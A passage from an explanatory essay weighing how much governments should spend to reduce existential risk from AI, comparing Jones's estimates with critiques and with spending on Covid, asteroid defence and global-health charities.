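He is probably correct. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would be $5 billion a year, less than 0.005% of world GDP and under 2% of the $310 billion that Jones recommends for the United States alone. Safety work that cut the risk by only about 1 in 680,000 would be worth $5 billion to Americans. Yet Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, reports that Congress and the President were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while maintaining spending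 on asteroid defence.

Better accounts might not settle the total spent on safety, because it is hard to say what counts. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes this point about Jones's model in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell.

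The gap also doesn't mean that safety researchers could use $310 billion next year. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, that sum would pay for 310,000 people, in a field that had about 400 in 2022. It would also roughly equal all US investment in AI, which Lashkari put at about 1% of GDP in 2025. Increasing the budget quickly, but continuing to fund only the work that produced results, would waste less money.

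### Does the money make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk of extinction. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an online post about Jones's paper, asked what Jones had assumed about that effect. The commenter also noted that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

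Jones's simulations allow for spending that has no effect, but not for spending that raises the risk. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because it helps companies deploy dangerous systems sooner. The expected reduction is then 0.002 percentage points, and the most Americans should pay for the programme falls from $340 billion to $68 billion. Research into which programmes lower the risk and which raise it would be worth a lot of money.

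In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If slowing down were the only method, the benefits would no longer cancel, since people would have to wait for them. The deaths and lost income during the delay would then count against slowing down, as in the timing models.

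Gans probably overstates this, because companies can test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work inside and protect them from theft while development continues. But he is right that no one has shown these methods can control a superintelligence, so a government that relied on them alone could spend a great deal and still leave most of the danger.

### Covid and asteroids

Jones's best-known comparison is with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% risk of death. He accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out how many more people would have died without that sacrifice.

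Lashkari adds that Covid had a clear death toll and well-defined costs, while the threat from AI is more speculative. He suggests climate change as another parallel, although its trends are easier to predict. He estimates that the US spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing it.

Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Preventing extinction, by contrast, protects every country, including those that pay nothing. American lives make up about a quarter of the income-scaled price of extinction, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores about three-quarters of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States under their cautious assumptions,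 but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Chevalier prefers asteroid defence as a guide because it also protects everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country, lowering the probability over ten years by about 1 in 83,000. For 340 million people, that saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much. If Americans are really willing to pay only $0.75 million per life, they would support much smaller safety budgets than Jones's.

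That conclusion depends on Chevalier's assumption that more money would have bought more protection at the same price. If the remaining asteroids are much harder to find or deflect, the government may have bought the cheap protection and stopped. Low spending may also reflect how budgets are made rather than what the public wants. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all.

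### Cheaper ways to save lives

The same money could save lives elsewhere with far more certainty. The charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for roughly $5,000, or one two-thousandth of the $10 million at which Jones values a life. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation for $400 billion, or about $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would cost $16,000 per life, about three times what the charities spend.

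For someone deciding where to give the next $1 billion, this is a serious objection. At $5,000 a life, the money would save 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation, AI safety work would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41,000. Anyone who also values future generations would accept a smaller cut.

The comparison with malaria nets doesn't work for national budgets. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people, as many as die each year from all causes, but charities would run out of such cheap opportunities long before spending that much. Governments also spend most of their safety budgets on their own citizens, and Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved. A government that already requires road and pollution measures costing up to $10 million a life can't reject the package as too expensive because malaria nets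 save lives for less, since it isn't buying the nets either.
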